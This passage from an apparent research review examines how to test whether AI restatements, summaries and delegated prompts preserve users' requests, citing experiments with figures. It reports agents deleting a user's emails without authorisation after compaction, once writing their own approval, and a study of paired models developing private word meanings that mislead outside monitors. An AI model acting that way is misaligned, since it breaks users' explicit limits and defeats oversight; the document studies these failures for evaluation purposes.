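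LeanScorer did best, and it involves no blinding. One model call lists the conditions and conclusions in the problem, and another rates how well the Lean version expresses each one. The translation fails if it has a single major inconsistency. Checking item by item may therefore matter at least as much as hiding the request.

LeanScorer occasionally passed theorems that stated all the right conditions but concluded only "true", which claims nothing about the problem. A blind reader might catch this flaw, because it would have little to report when asked what such a theorem establishes. An evaluator could combine the two methods by having the judge check the blind reader's account against each item in an answer key.

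*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared a direct judge with a blind back-translation on three large projects that had translated mathematical texts into Lean. The two checks found similar shares of unfaithful statements: 42 and 40 per cent in one project, 25 and 26 per cent in another, and 18 and 19 per cent in the third. But they agreed on only 72.6 to 78.4 per cent of individual statements, which is a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The checks therefore often disagreed about which statements were unfaithful, even though their totals were close.

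It is hard to say which check was right more often, because two of the researchers reviewed 20 of the direct judge's verdicts and agreed with 18, but didn't review the back-translations in the same way. They chose a judge from another model family for the back-translations to avoid shared blind spots, but DeepSeek V4 Pro read the Lean code in both checks, so any misreading could affect both. In one project, the English text for 1,834 of 1,864 statements was the formalising system's own description, so a match mostly shows that the system's outputs were consistent with each other.

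Their scoring rule would also need to change before it could be used on restatements. The judge checks whether each text implies the other, but accepts a Lean theorem that proves more than the textbook claims. This makes sense in mathematics because a stronger theorem still proves the textbook's claim. But a restatement that is stricter than the user's request, such as one that adds a four-star requirement, should fail.

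### Hiding the user's intent from the restater

Evaluators can also blind the restater. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify-Then-Search*, tested whether models ask useful questions before a web search. They started with 518 full queries based on real searches on Baidu and removed details such as the time or place. The protocol then has three steps:

1. The model under test sees only the shortened query and asks one to three questions.
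2. A simulated user, who can see the full query, answers only what each question asks, and replies "unknown" if the full query doesn't say.
3. A rewriter combines the shortened query with the questions and answers, without ever seeing the full query.

In the paper's example, the full query is "best universities for AI in Europe for master's study" and the shortened one is "best universities for AI". If the model asks about the region, the rewriter can add Europe, but it can't add the master's degree because nobody has mentioned it.

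Every condition in the new query must come from the shortened query or from an answer, so invented conditions are easy to spot. When an answer was "unknown", the rewriter left that detail open more than 98 per cent of the time. In ordinary use, a restater has to see the whole request, so this protocol can't test it directly. But an evaluator can still check whether each condition in a restatement comes from something the user wrote.

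The scoring is less independent than the rewriting. One model, ERNIE-4.5-Turbo, simulated the user, did the rewriting, extracted the facts that a good answer should contain, and judged whether the answer contained them. When GPT-5.2 asked one question, the score rose by 7.0 points, from 19.4 to 26.5 out of 100. GPT-based and Claude-based judges ranked the systems in the same order, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the judge, falling to 2.1 and 2.4 points respectively. These two judges also gave higher scores when no questions were asked, so they may simply have been more generous.

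### Which party needs the user's constraints

In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues showed through revision experiments that blinding the wrong party does harm. In the version most relevant here, the researchers removed every requirement about matters such as format, length and structure from the user's request before the judge saw it. Software counted how many constraints the answers met before and after revision.

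Revisions based on the judge's feedback fixed 28 constraints and broke 66, and the pass rate fell by 8 points. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it feedback, the pass rate rose by 5.9 points. Feedback from a judge without access to the user's constraints can therefore lead to worse revisions than no feedback.

The judge needs to see everything the user asked for, because it decides whether the restatement is faithful. The blind reader can still work from a single text, because it only reports the request in that text.

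| Party | Should see | Should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Restater | The request and any earlier conversation | The answer key |
| Blind reader | The restatement and whatever else its real recipient will have | The request and the answer key |
| Judge | Every instruction the user gave, or the answer key, and the blind reader's account | The restatement, at least until it has given a verdict |

The judge needs to see more than the user's latest message. If the user ruled out bookings ten messages earlier and the evaluator gives the judge only the last message, the judge is in the same position as the one in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

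Hiding the restatement from the judge is the most debatable entry. It helped claimcheck on all four languages, but it also prevents the judge from correcting a blind reader's mistake. A reasonable compromise is to let a person see all three texts whenever the judge flags a problem, although this won't catch mistakes that led the judge to pass a restatement.

A single judge that restates the material and then judges it can't replace two separate parties. Kumar and colleagues had a judge restate a source before looking for errors in a summary of it. Restating first lowered the judge's accuracy from 70.0 to 66.5 per cent, even though most of its restatements were faithful. For a judge that couldn't see the source, it cut the share of errors found from 83 to 65 per cent. The researchers think the judge may have been confirming its own reconstruction. This was a single run on one dataset, but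 it is a reason to keep the steps in separate calls.

### From specifications to English

Nearly all of this evidence comes from formal specifications, which suit back-translation because, as Meek and colleagues note, models find it easier to turn formal language into English than the reverse. An English restatement needs no translation, so a blind reader may simply repeat it. If it does, the judge is comparing the restatement directly with the request, and using a blind reader has added little.

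An evaluator could avoid this by asking the blind reader the same questions about every restatement: what the recipient must deliver, which limits are firm and which are preferences, and what the recipient must not do and until when. The reader must be able to answer "not stated." A question written for a particular request, such as "May the recipient book a room?", would reveal that booking matters. This seems a natural extension of claimcheck, but it needs testing.

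A restatement that repeats the request word for word will pass, usually correctly, but it doesn't show how well the restater rewords requests. A restater that copies 60 per cent of requests and gets a third of the others wrong still scores 87 per cent. Evaluators should therefore report results for copied and reworded requests separately.

A word-for-word copy of a request can also be unfaithful. Suppose the user, looking at a list of hotels, writes "Tell me more about the second one", and the restater forwards those words to a subagent that can't see the list. A judge with the whole conversation knows which hotel the user means and may see nothing wrong. A blind reader who has only the subagent's information would report that the text doesn't identify a hotel.

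The blind reader's error can also hide the restater's. Suppose the restater drops the ban on booking, but the blind reader assumes that careful assistants ask first and writes that the recipient should check with the user before reserving. The judge finds the expected condition and passes the restatement. To prevent this, the evaluator can require the blind reader to quote the words in the restatement that support each point, and use software to confirm that the quotations appear there. A person may still need to check that each quotation supports its point.

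Ambiguity in a restatement is harder to detect when the restater and the reader interpret it the same way. Suppose a user asks for a list of three hotels, and the restatement is "Secure three options". A blind reader from the same model family might interpret this as a request to list hotels, so the judge would find no error. Another model or a human assistant might reserve three rooms.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of this. The paper concerns pairs of models in which the first describes another model's internal state in English and the second reconstructs the state from that description. If the first model consistently swaps the meanings of words and the second swaps them back, the reconstruction is just as accurate, but the description misleads an outsider. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that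 an outsider will understand the description correctly.

Denamganaï also tested for such private meanings by replacing the partner with one from another model family. The replacement did no worse than the original partner in one of the two systems studied. In the other, the original partner did better on some tests, which suggests that the pair had developed its own conventions.

The right blind reader for a restatement depends on who will rely on it. If it only goes to a subagent running on the same model, a meaning the two share does no harm, and that model is a suitable reader. If the user will read it, or the developer may switch to a different subagent, the evaluator needs a person or a model from another family. Giving the same restatements to both kinds of reader would show where their accounts differ, and so which wordings are risky to pass on.

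## Acting on the restatement and checking the result

In an outcome test, an agent carries out the task using the restatement, without seeing anything the user wrote. A blind reader, by contrast, only reports what the restatement asks for. The evaluator then checks the agent's result against the original request. For the Lisbon request, the agent could work on a copy of a hotel website, and the evaluator would check both the list of hotels and the site's record of reservations. A booking in that record would break the user's ban, even if the restatement looked reasonable.

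### Checks and controls

The check should need as little interpretation as possible. Software can test whether each hotel has a room for under €120 on the right dates. The evaluator can check a log for forbidden actions by the agent, or compare the answer to a factual question with a known fact. The evaluator should choose these checks before the restater writes anything. In Mitra and colleagues' comparison of plans, people rated the plans but nobody carried them out, so the comparison didn't test outcomes.

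A bad result doesn't prove the restatement was bad, since the agent might have booked a room even if it had seen the ban. Two control runs help separate the causes.

| Text the agent receives | What a reservation would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original request | The agent books even when told not to |
| The restatement | The restatement, the agent or both are at fault |
| The restatement with the ban restored | Something besides the missing ban is at fault |

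Suppose the agent makes a reservation in 2 of 100 runs when given the request, 30 of 100 when given the restatement, and 4 of 100 when given the repaired restatement. The missing ban then explains most of the difference between the request and the restatement. If the repaired restatement still led to reservations in 20 runs, some other wording, such as "Secure three hotels", would probably be contributing.

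The agent should also get any framing text the real recipient would get. The coding agent Pi, for example, opens every compacted conversation with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier history. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent unaware of what is missing has little reason to look for it. A test that omits this kind of notice could make the restatement seem more harmful than it is in use.

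### Unauthorised deletions in an inbox

Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on an incident from February 2026, in which an agent reportedly began deleting a user's emails after compaction. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool required no approval, so that instruction was the only safeguard against premature deletion.

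When a conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the same model summarised it. The researchers took 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going". None of the phrases authorised a deletion. They then repeated all 100 sessions with the user's instruction restated in the first message after the summary.

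| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before the summary | 0 of 100 |
| After the summary | 30 of 100 |
| After the summary, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

Restating the instruction removed more than half of the violations. In the other 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the instruction was visible. Once it wrote its own approval, and once it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. The rest of the summary may have contributed to these deletions. In the session that the paper illustrates, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and restating the ban doesn't correct that change.

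The zero in the first row is a weaker control than it looks because it comes from the earlier part of the same sessions, when the agent still had much of the inbox to read and perhaps less reason to start deleting. A better comparison would continue the sessions past the same point with the full conversation, but the experiment didn't include one.

The researchers also checked whether each summary still contained the instruction.

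| Summary | Sessions with a deletion | Sessions without one | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the instruction | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Lost the instruction | 28 | 47 | 75 |

The summary lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. An evaluator who looked only for deletions would have missed the loss in 47 of them, and would have wrongly blamed the summary in two sessions where it had kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 37 per cent of the sessions that had lost the instruction and 8 per cent of those that had kept it. This gap is less certain than it would be if each session had its own summary, because each summary was used in five sessions and only five summaries kept the instruction.

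Repeating the test exposes more of the summaries that lost the instruction. If every such summary carried the same 37 per cent risk of deletion, five runs from one of them would produce at least one deletion about 90 per cent of the time. But some summaries probably lead to deletion much more often than others, so the real figure would be lower. Reading the summary as well as running the test is quicker than repeating the test. The 30 sessions with deletions may matter most for deciding whether to trust this agent with an inbox. But in the 47 sessions that lost the instruction without a deletion, the agent was also working from an unfaithful summary, which might have led a different agent to do harm.

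### Effective retention

The inbox experiment covers only one constraint, while CONPACT, a test suite that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, covers 15. They wrote side constraints such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and planted them in 150 long conversations, 50 each from chat, tool use and research. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each constraint survived compaction. A person labelled 50 examples without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts, and the two agreed on all 50.

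On average, only 17 per cent of the constraints survived. This matches the plain average of 24 combinations of method and setting, which ranged from 0 to 98 per cent. Two of the methods don't write a restatement, and they kept almost none of the constraints. One keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes words it predicts are unnecessary. The four set-ups in which an open-weight model wrote a summary averaged 9 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer conversations with two prompts, averaged 50 per cent.

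The test was deliberately hard. In these runs, each constraint appeared only once, at the very start of a chat history that combined more than a hundred separate conversations on average. Retention was much better when the constraint came late or the conversation was short. With one model and prompt in the tool-use setting, retention rose from 36 per cent when the constraint was in the first user turn to 80 per cent when it was in the last. The 81 per cent retention that Salle and colleagues measured in real coding sessions is probably closer to what a programmer would see.

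A constraint can also survive in a summary without affecting what the next model does. To measure the effect, the researchers asked a model to choose between a response that complied with the constraint and one that broke it, and compared its choices in four conditions. The results below are for the tool-use setting, with gpt-oss-120b writing the summaries under the Pi agent's prompt and also making the choices.

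| What the model received | Compliant choices |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, no constraint | 46.1% |
| Full conversation with the constraint | 65.1% |
| Summary of the conversation with the constraint | 60.7% |
| Summary, with the constraint added at the end | 98.4% |

A compliance rate of 60.7 per cent sounds moderately good until one sees that the model chose the compliant response 46.1 per cent of the time without any constraint. Effective retention corrects for this:

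effective retention = (compacted − no constraint) / (upper bound − no constraint)

The upper bound is the last row of the table, where the constraint comes immediately before the question. The result is (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 14.6 / 52.3, or 28 per cent. The summaries kept 36.3 per cent of the constraints, so even a constraint that survived seems to have had less influence inside a summary than at the end of the text.

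The choice of upper bound makes a large difference. With the full conversation, the model complied only 65.1 per cent of the time, presumably because the constraint was so far back. Measured against that, the summary preserved 14.6 of 19.0 points, or 77 per cent. The first figure measures how far the summary falls short of a well-placed reminder, and the second measures how much compliance the user lost through compaction. An evaluator who reports only one should explain what it measures.

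Acting on the original can produce worse results than acting on the restatement. When the researchers had Qwen3-30B make the choices, it complied 45.7 per cent of the time with the full conversation and 59.8 per cent with a summary. It complied 44.5 per cent of the time when the full conversation lacked the constraint, so it was practically ignoring the constraint when it was included. With the constraint at the end, it complied 99.9 per cent of the time. An evaluator can therefore learn little about the restatement from a poor result on the original request until they have also tried the repaired version.

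The formula is unreliable for low values. The method that deletes words kept none of the constraints in the tool-use setting, yet its effective retention was 7.5 per cent. Apparently, shortening a conversation can change the model's choices even if the conversation never contained a constraint. A cleaner baseline would be a summary of the conversation without the constraint, so that both texts are short. Until someone runs that comparison, single-digit values are hard to tell from zero.

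Two-way choices are also less realistic than free action. For six constraints whose effects were visible in behaviour, the researchers let the model write a response or call a tool. When the summary had lost the ban on sending messages, the model sent Sarah an email on request. Effective retention was 5.5 per cent in this test, compared with 11.2 per cent for multiple choice on the same six constraints. GPT-5.4 graded the free responses but could not judge some of them. Depending on how those are counted, effective retention lies between −9.4 and 8.5 per cent, which is consistent with no effect.

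### When a good result hides a lost instruction

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues. The compaction methods kept between 0.8 and 28.6 per cent of them, but the model still chose the compliant response 80 to 86 per cent of the time. The method that kept 0.8 per cent led to 80.2 per cent compliance. An evaluator who looked only at compliance would think that little had gone wrong.

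Many of these constraints probably require what a programming model would do anyway, such as leaving unrelated code alone. The agents that produced the conversations had also seen the constraints, so their later work may still contain traces of them. The researchers couldn't calculate effective retention because deleting the original sentence doesn't recreate a conversation in which the user never wrote it.

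An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing instructions that go against the agent's habits. Before the main test, they run the request several times with the instruction removed. If the agent still does what the instruction asked in nearly every run, the item can't show whether a restatement lost the instruction, and the evaluator needs a different one. For example, a ban on booking is a poor test item for an agent that never books without asking. A ban on a particular hotel chain might work better, because the agent has no reason to avoid that chain by default.

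A benchmark score can also stay nearly the same when a summary loses information. Salle and colleagues forced coding agents to compact their conversations at different lengths. The OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average with the lowest limit, and no more than about twice with the highest. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, although the first summary in the program-rebuilding task lost about one of the task's three rules.

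The agents could reread their files to recover what they were building, but not the rules. The score for that task was the share of software tests the finished program passed, so it didn't depend on whether the agents had obeyed the rules. The equivalent mistake in the Lisbon case would be checking the three hotels but not the reservation log. The agents also weren't acting on the summary alone, because they had access to the files. If an evaluator leaves the original request in a file the agent can open, the outcome may depend more on the file than on the restatement.

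It also matters whether a recorded violation began before or after the restatement. Some agents in the study started breaking the rules of the program-rebuilding task before their first summary, so the loss of rules from the summaries can't explain why they started. The researchers suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may be less inclined to repeat that rule in a summary. If so, the violation would cause the unfaithful restatement.

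### Delegated questions with known answers

Outcome tests are simplest when each request has one correct answer. Stojanovska and colleagues (November 2026) used sets of questions about book publication dates, Nobel laureates' ages when they won, economic growth rates and product launch dates. Each set had one version about facts from before the models' training ended and another about newer facts. They compared two setups. In the first, a single agent could search the web. In the second, a model called an orchestrator couldn't search and passed each item to a subagent that could.

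| Set-up | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Compulsory delegation did as well as a single agent on older facts but was nine points behind on newer ones. These are averages over four models and four sets of questions, and some combinations of model and question set did better with delegation. The newer sets are also small, with 20 prompts about books and 12 about Nobel laureates.

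One reason for the gap may be that orchestrators often added details when they restated the question, such as the author or the type of work. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified a type, the type was right for 93 per cent of the older books and only 6 per cent of the newer ones. In one case, it turned a question about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, into one about a song with the same title. The subagent correctly reported that the song came out in 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question.

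Wrong details can also make a subagent ignore the evidence. GPT-5 sent a subagent to look for a film called *The Calamity Club*. The correct 2026 novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but it guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that guess on to the user.

Familiar items can hide this habit in two ways. An orchestrator that adds "the novel by Kristen Ashley" from memory is usually right about an older book, so the addition is harmless and may help the search. Even if the restatement is misleading, the subagent may already know the answer. Without any search, GPT-5 got 93 per cent of the older books right and none of the newer ones. An evaluator who used only famous books could therefore conclude that the orchestrator restates questions well when its guesses just happened to be correct.

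The same applies to private facts. A restater that adds breakfast to a hotel request will look faithful if every test user wants breakfast. Some test requests should include unusual preferences, so that a sensible guess gives the wrong result.

The prompt quoted in the paper for the book questions asks for the release year of "each of the following" and lists the titles, apparently without saying that they are books. The researchers also counted "novel" as an added detail. The wording therefore allows *The Night We Met* to be read as a song, so GPT-5 guessed wrongly but didn't contradict the user. Wrong guesses and contradictions get the same result in the outcome test, so an evaluator has to compare the restatement with the request to tell them apart.

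### How much of the loss comes from the restatement?

The nine-point gap can't all be put down to restated questions, because delegation differs from a single agent's work in several other ways:

- Failed web pages did more damage under delegation. When a site refused access, single agents still got 73 per cent of the affected items right, compared with 54 per cent under compulsory delegation. A subagent may not report the failure, so the orchestrator can't work around it.
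- Agents sometimes repeated a search with only trivial changes. This happened in 11 per cent of consecutive searches under delegation and 7 per cent for single agents.
- Orchestrators sometimes delegated an item again although the first answer had been correct. Occasionally they also rejected a correct answer. One model overruled a subagent's correct date of 2016 for a book because it remembered 2022.

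Some of GPT-5's loss of accuracy on economic growth questions clearly came from communication after the question had been sent. Its accuracy on newer figures fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 when it had to delegate. The drop was bigger than on books, even though country names are much harder to mistake for something else than book titles are. Telling subagents to report inaccessible pages raised the score to 0.44. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 0.73 to 0.64, so it isn't a general remedy.

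The single agent is an imperfect control because it changes the whole set-up as well as the wording. A more direct test would keep the orchestrator, subagents and search limits, but have software send the user's own words for each item. The difference in results between that version and ordinary delegation would come from the restatement. A third version could add "These are all books" to the orchestrator's wording to show how much of the loss comes from that one missing detail.

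### Separating intent, wording and noise

Models give different results on repeated runs, so one booking from a restatement and none from the request may mean nothing. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, offer a way to separate such noise from the effects of wording. They split the variation in a model's answers into three parts:

1. Intent: how much the average answer changes when the user wants something different.
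2. Wording: how much the average answer changes between wordings of the same intent.
3. Noise: how much answers vary when the model receives the same text repeatedly.

If I is the intent, p the wording and v the answer, scaled so that its total variance is 1, then

Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)] = 1

where E is an average and Var a variance. The three terms are the shares for intent, wording and noise. Ideally, nearly all the systematic variation would come from intent.

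The researchers tested five Llama and Gemma models on estimation questions, such as how many hours a month a city department spends coordinating events. For each question, they combined 12 intents with ten wordings and collected 25 answers to each combination. On average, intent accounted for 38.5 per cent of the variation in answers, wording for 15.7 and noise for 45.8. In an extreme case, one model's estimates clustered around 40 hours for some wordings of the event question and above 100 for others.

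The method could treat a request and its restatement as two wordings and compare them. For example, an agent might act on each text 25 times for two users, one who doesn't want anything booked yet and one who wants the best hotel booked.

| User's intent | Bookings from the request | Bookings from the restatement |
|---|---|---|
| No booking yet | 1 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Book the best hotel | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

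If a booking counts as 1 and no booking as 0, intent explains 56.6 per cent of the variation, wording 6.7 per cent and noise 36.7 per cent. Wording's share is small even though the restatement raised unauthorised bookings from 4 to 40 per cent. Including the second user's results lowers that share, but even for the first user alone, wording explains only 19 per cent. The split is useful for checking whether a difference exceeds the noise, while the change in bookings for each request is a better measure of how serious the difference is.

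Some effect of wording is normal, as the study's figures show, so the evaluator should also run several paraphrases that people have confirmed to be faithful and check whether the restatement shifts the results more than these paraphrases do. Each text needs enough runs, because chance differences between small samples inflate the wording share. Kunievsky and Evans suggest at least 20 to 30 answers per combination for the simple calculation. In their own analysis, they used a statistical model that corrects for small samples.

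Their estimate of the effect of wording may be slightly too high, because any change of meaning in their paraphrases would count as an effect of wording. GPT-4.1 produced the paraphrases by translating each question through other languages and back, then removed those it judged to have changed the meaning. Two people checked 200 of the remaining paraphrases. One judged that 95 per cent preserved the intent, and the other judged that 91 per cent did.

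A more basic limit is that the method measures consistency rather than correctness. An agent that books a room every time, from either text, has a wording share of zero, even if that is the wrong action. The researchers describe a variant that scores each answer as right or wrong before splitting the variation, which would show whether failures depend on the wording. But an agent that always fails still produces no variation to split, so the success rate has to be reported alongside the shares.

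### When an outcome test becomes circular

Acting on a restatement makes the evaluation independent only if the list of things to check comes from the request, not from the restater. If a model grades the Lisbon results by the rule "Keep the task, leave out remarks on procedure", the rule doesn't require the model to open the reservation log, however objective that record is.

The inbox experiment avoids this problem. The user never approved a deletion, so every successful call to the delete tool was a violation that software could count. GPT-5.4's grading of free responses in CONPACT involves more judgement, but it isn't circular in this sense, because the researchers wrote the constraints before any model summarised them.

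The constraints from real software issues are less independent. One model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the constraints, settled disagreements between its own separate readings, and wrote and reviewed the questions that tested compliance. People checked the constraints it extracted, which should catch false ones. But if the model missed a constraint, no question tested it, so losing that constraint couldn't affect the score.

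The variance method can become circular if intent is defined by the agent's behaviour. Kunievsky and Evans remark that two prompts have the same intent if they reliably produce the same distribution of answers. That definition may suit the study of a model's consistency, but it would make the faithfulness of a restatement depend on how the agent behaves. If an agent never books without permission, a request that forbids booking and a restatement that omits the ban would count as having the same intent. The evaluator therefore has to decide which texts share an intent before running the agent on them.

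A simulated user can also turn the restatement into the standard. If a model plays the user after reading only the summary, it may act as if the user wanted the promotional emails deleted. It then agrees when the agent asks whether to go ahead, and the log shows an authorised deletion. Wang and colleagues used fixed phrases that never gave permission. A more natural conversation would need a simulated user that works from the original request and treats "don't act until I tell you to" as still in force.

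## Asking the person who made the request

The person who made the request (the requester) knows what they meant by it. For the Lisbon request, they can say how near to the conference centre is near enough, and whether €120 is the price per room or per person. A simulated user knows only what the evaluator has written down. A hired annotator has only the text of the request, as the restater does, and can misread it in the same way.

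Some questions have no right answer apart from what the requester wants. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, give the example of a pattern that should recognise the countries of North America. Whether it should accept Caribbean countries depends on what the user meant, so a better model couldn't settle it. *LTLGuard* (2026), on turning written requirements into formal logic, notes that nobody can fully evaluate the meaning of such translations because no authoritative ground truth exists. The requester's judgement is probably the closest substitute for that ground truth.

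Some studies have no real user to ask. Mitra and colleagues had models write the conversations in RECAP, so their annotators had to infer the goals of fictional users.

The requester also knows things the restater couldn't have known. A requester who wants breakfast but never said so might reject every restatement that leaves it out, although the gap is in the request. To be fair to the restater, someone other than the requester should mark which of the requester's wishes appear in the conversation, and the evaluator should count the rest separately.

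### When other people infer the intent

In *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, Shah, White and colleagues (2023) show how much people can work out about a request without asking the person who made it. They wanted to label what users of Microsoft's Bing Chat were trying to do, and such a label is a very short restatement. GPT-4 read 1,000 conversations and proposed categories, which two researchers merged into five: information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure.

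The researchers warn of a feedback loop when a model both creates and applies the categories. If GPT-4 overlooks a kind of intent, it creates no category for it and sorts those conversations into the existing ones, which hides the omission. They therefore brought in human annotators. Two annotators disagreed on seven of the first ten conversation segments and six of the next ten. Disagreement fell to 20 per cent after discussion, clearer definitions and examples of what didn't belong in each category. On 124 new conversations, Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between two annotators and 0.72 between GPT-4 and the majority of three.

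Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether a user wanted a fact or wanted to learn. One annotator tended to label questions such as "Does the state of Washington have income tax?" as learning. In 12 of the 124 conversations, people chose learning and GPT-4 chose information retrieval. The researchers acknowledge that they had no ground truth here because they couldn't reach the original users, who alone could have said which label was right. They still concluded that GPT-4's labels were better, since it didn't speculate beyond the text and gave much the same labels in five runs. But consistency doesn't show that the labels were right, because a model can misread a request the same way every time.

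The researchers relied less on people when they built a second set of categories. GPT-4 created the categories from 1,000 requests, then labelled the same requests and put none under "other", which the researchers took as a sign that the categories were complete. In a manual check, 95 of 100 labels followed the definitions, but as in Hao and colleagues' study, such a check can't show that the categories are complete.

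Later work has added other sources. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) combines automatically generated categories with some from product managers, then uses GPT-4.1-mini to apply them. *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (2024) tested an extended version of Shah and colleagues' categories in a survey of 411 people, and *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) had 712 participants verify a similar set. Surveys come closer to asking the requester, but a user who finds the categories sensible hasn't confirmed that a model classified their own request correctly.

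### Three ways to ask

Suppose the restater drops the ban on booking and writes: "Find three hotels in Lisbon for 14–17 May under €120 a night, near the conference centre if possible." An evaluator could ask the requester about this restatement in three ways.

| Protocol | What the requester does | How the missing ban could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Reads the restatement and says whether it is right | The requester remembers the ban and notices that it isn't there |
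| Listing | Writes down what the restatement must keep before seeing it | "No booking yet" is on the list, and nothing in the restatement matches it |
| Concrete cases | Accepts or rejects things the assistant might do | The requester rejects "sends three hotels and reserves the cheapest", which the restatement allows |

Asking the requester to approve the restatement is the quickest method, but it invites agreement. Everything in the restatement is correct, so the requester has little reason to object, and nothing in it reminds them about booking. They would be more likely to notice an added star rating, because it would appear in the text. They may also read "find" as "find but don't book". Amster and colleagues hid the requirement from claimcheck's blind reader to avoid this kind of bias. Prasad and colleagues expect people who must approve complex formal texts to end up confirming them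 without real scrutiny, as people do with security and medical alerts.

A requester's list of what they wanted can serve as an answer key for checking the restatement. The evaluator should ask every requester the same general questions that would suit a blind reader, about deliverables, limits and prohibitions. People may leave out what seems obvious, such as the city, so the evaluator should compare the list with the original message and ask about any differences. The requester should see the restatement only after this step. Someone else can compare the restatement with the list, since the requester may be inclined to approve it.

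An evaluator can test the restatement by asking the requester about concrete cases. The restatement is too loose if it allows a case that the requester rejects, and too strict if it rules out one that they accept.

The evaluator can choose cases that settle several possibilities at once. TiCoder, a tool that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, does this for programming requests. It generates several programs and several tests, and gives each test a score:

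score = programs in the smaller group / programs in the larger group

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. An even split scores 1 and eliminates half of the programs whatever the user answers. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether the Lisbon price is per room or per person, or whether the assistant may book, which gives four possible readings. Asking about a €160 room shared by two people splits the readings evenly, and so does asking about a reservation at the cheapest hotel, so the two answers together identify one reading. A case that only one of the four readings allows would score 1/3 and might eliminate only that reading.

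### How well people catch errors

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, about half of them academics. The programs came from GPT-3.5, so the study is outdated as evidence about AI, though less so as evidence about people. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different assistant, and had to find the correct program among up to five suggestions or say that none was correct.

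| What the participant did | Average correctness | Reported mental load, out of 100 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the suggestions without guidance | 0.40 | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| First judged two tests with proposed results | 0.84 | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
| First supplied the results of two tests | 0.64 | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

Judging tests more than doubled correctness. Supplying the results is the closest parallel to listing, because participants commit to an answer before seeing the model's. The gain from supplying results over unguided review wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time.

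One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 proposed agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. The researchers caution that some people might have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. On another task, everyone rejected the two proposed results, which were both wrong, but one of five participants who had to supply a result got it wrong. So a proposed answer can help people as well as lead them. These participants had to work out each result, whereas a requester listing "no booking yet" only has to remember it, so listing may produce fewer errors than we would expect from the 0.64.

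Prasad and colleagues ran a larger and more recent comparison with a tool called PICK. People either chose from a list of formal candidates or classified example cases, and PICK used their classifications to eliminate candidates. Some who classified cases could also see the candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes, with 50 people in each condition. The first four problems use regular expressions (patterns for recognising text), and the last three use rules about who may access what.

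| Problem | Chose a candidate directly | Classified cases, candidates visible | Classified cases, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of the letters a and b | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times of day | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Dates, with no correct candidate | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Accounting records | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Student grades | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Servers and firewalls | 46 | 60 | 64 |

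Classifying cases worked better on every problem, though the gain was statistically significant in both versions only for letter strings, dates and accounting records. Experience with regular expressions did little to prevent mistakes. None of the 13 people who used them regularly and had to choose directly got both the letter strings and the dates right.

The 40-point gain on dates may partly reflect a general tendency among people who classified cases to reject every candidate, which was the correct outcome for dates. In the access-rule problems, they were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate as people who chose directly, even though a correct candidate existed. This mistake is usually safer than accepting a wrong candidate, because the user learns that something is wrong and can rephrase the request.

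A third experiment used linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Novices who classified cases got 56 per cent right, compared with 43 and 44 per cent for trained people in two earlier studies. But the trained people had to write their own formulas, while the novices only had to narrow down a set that included the correct one.

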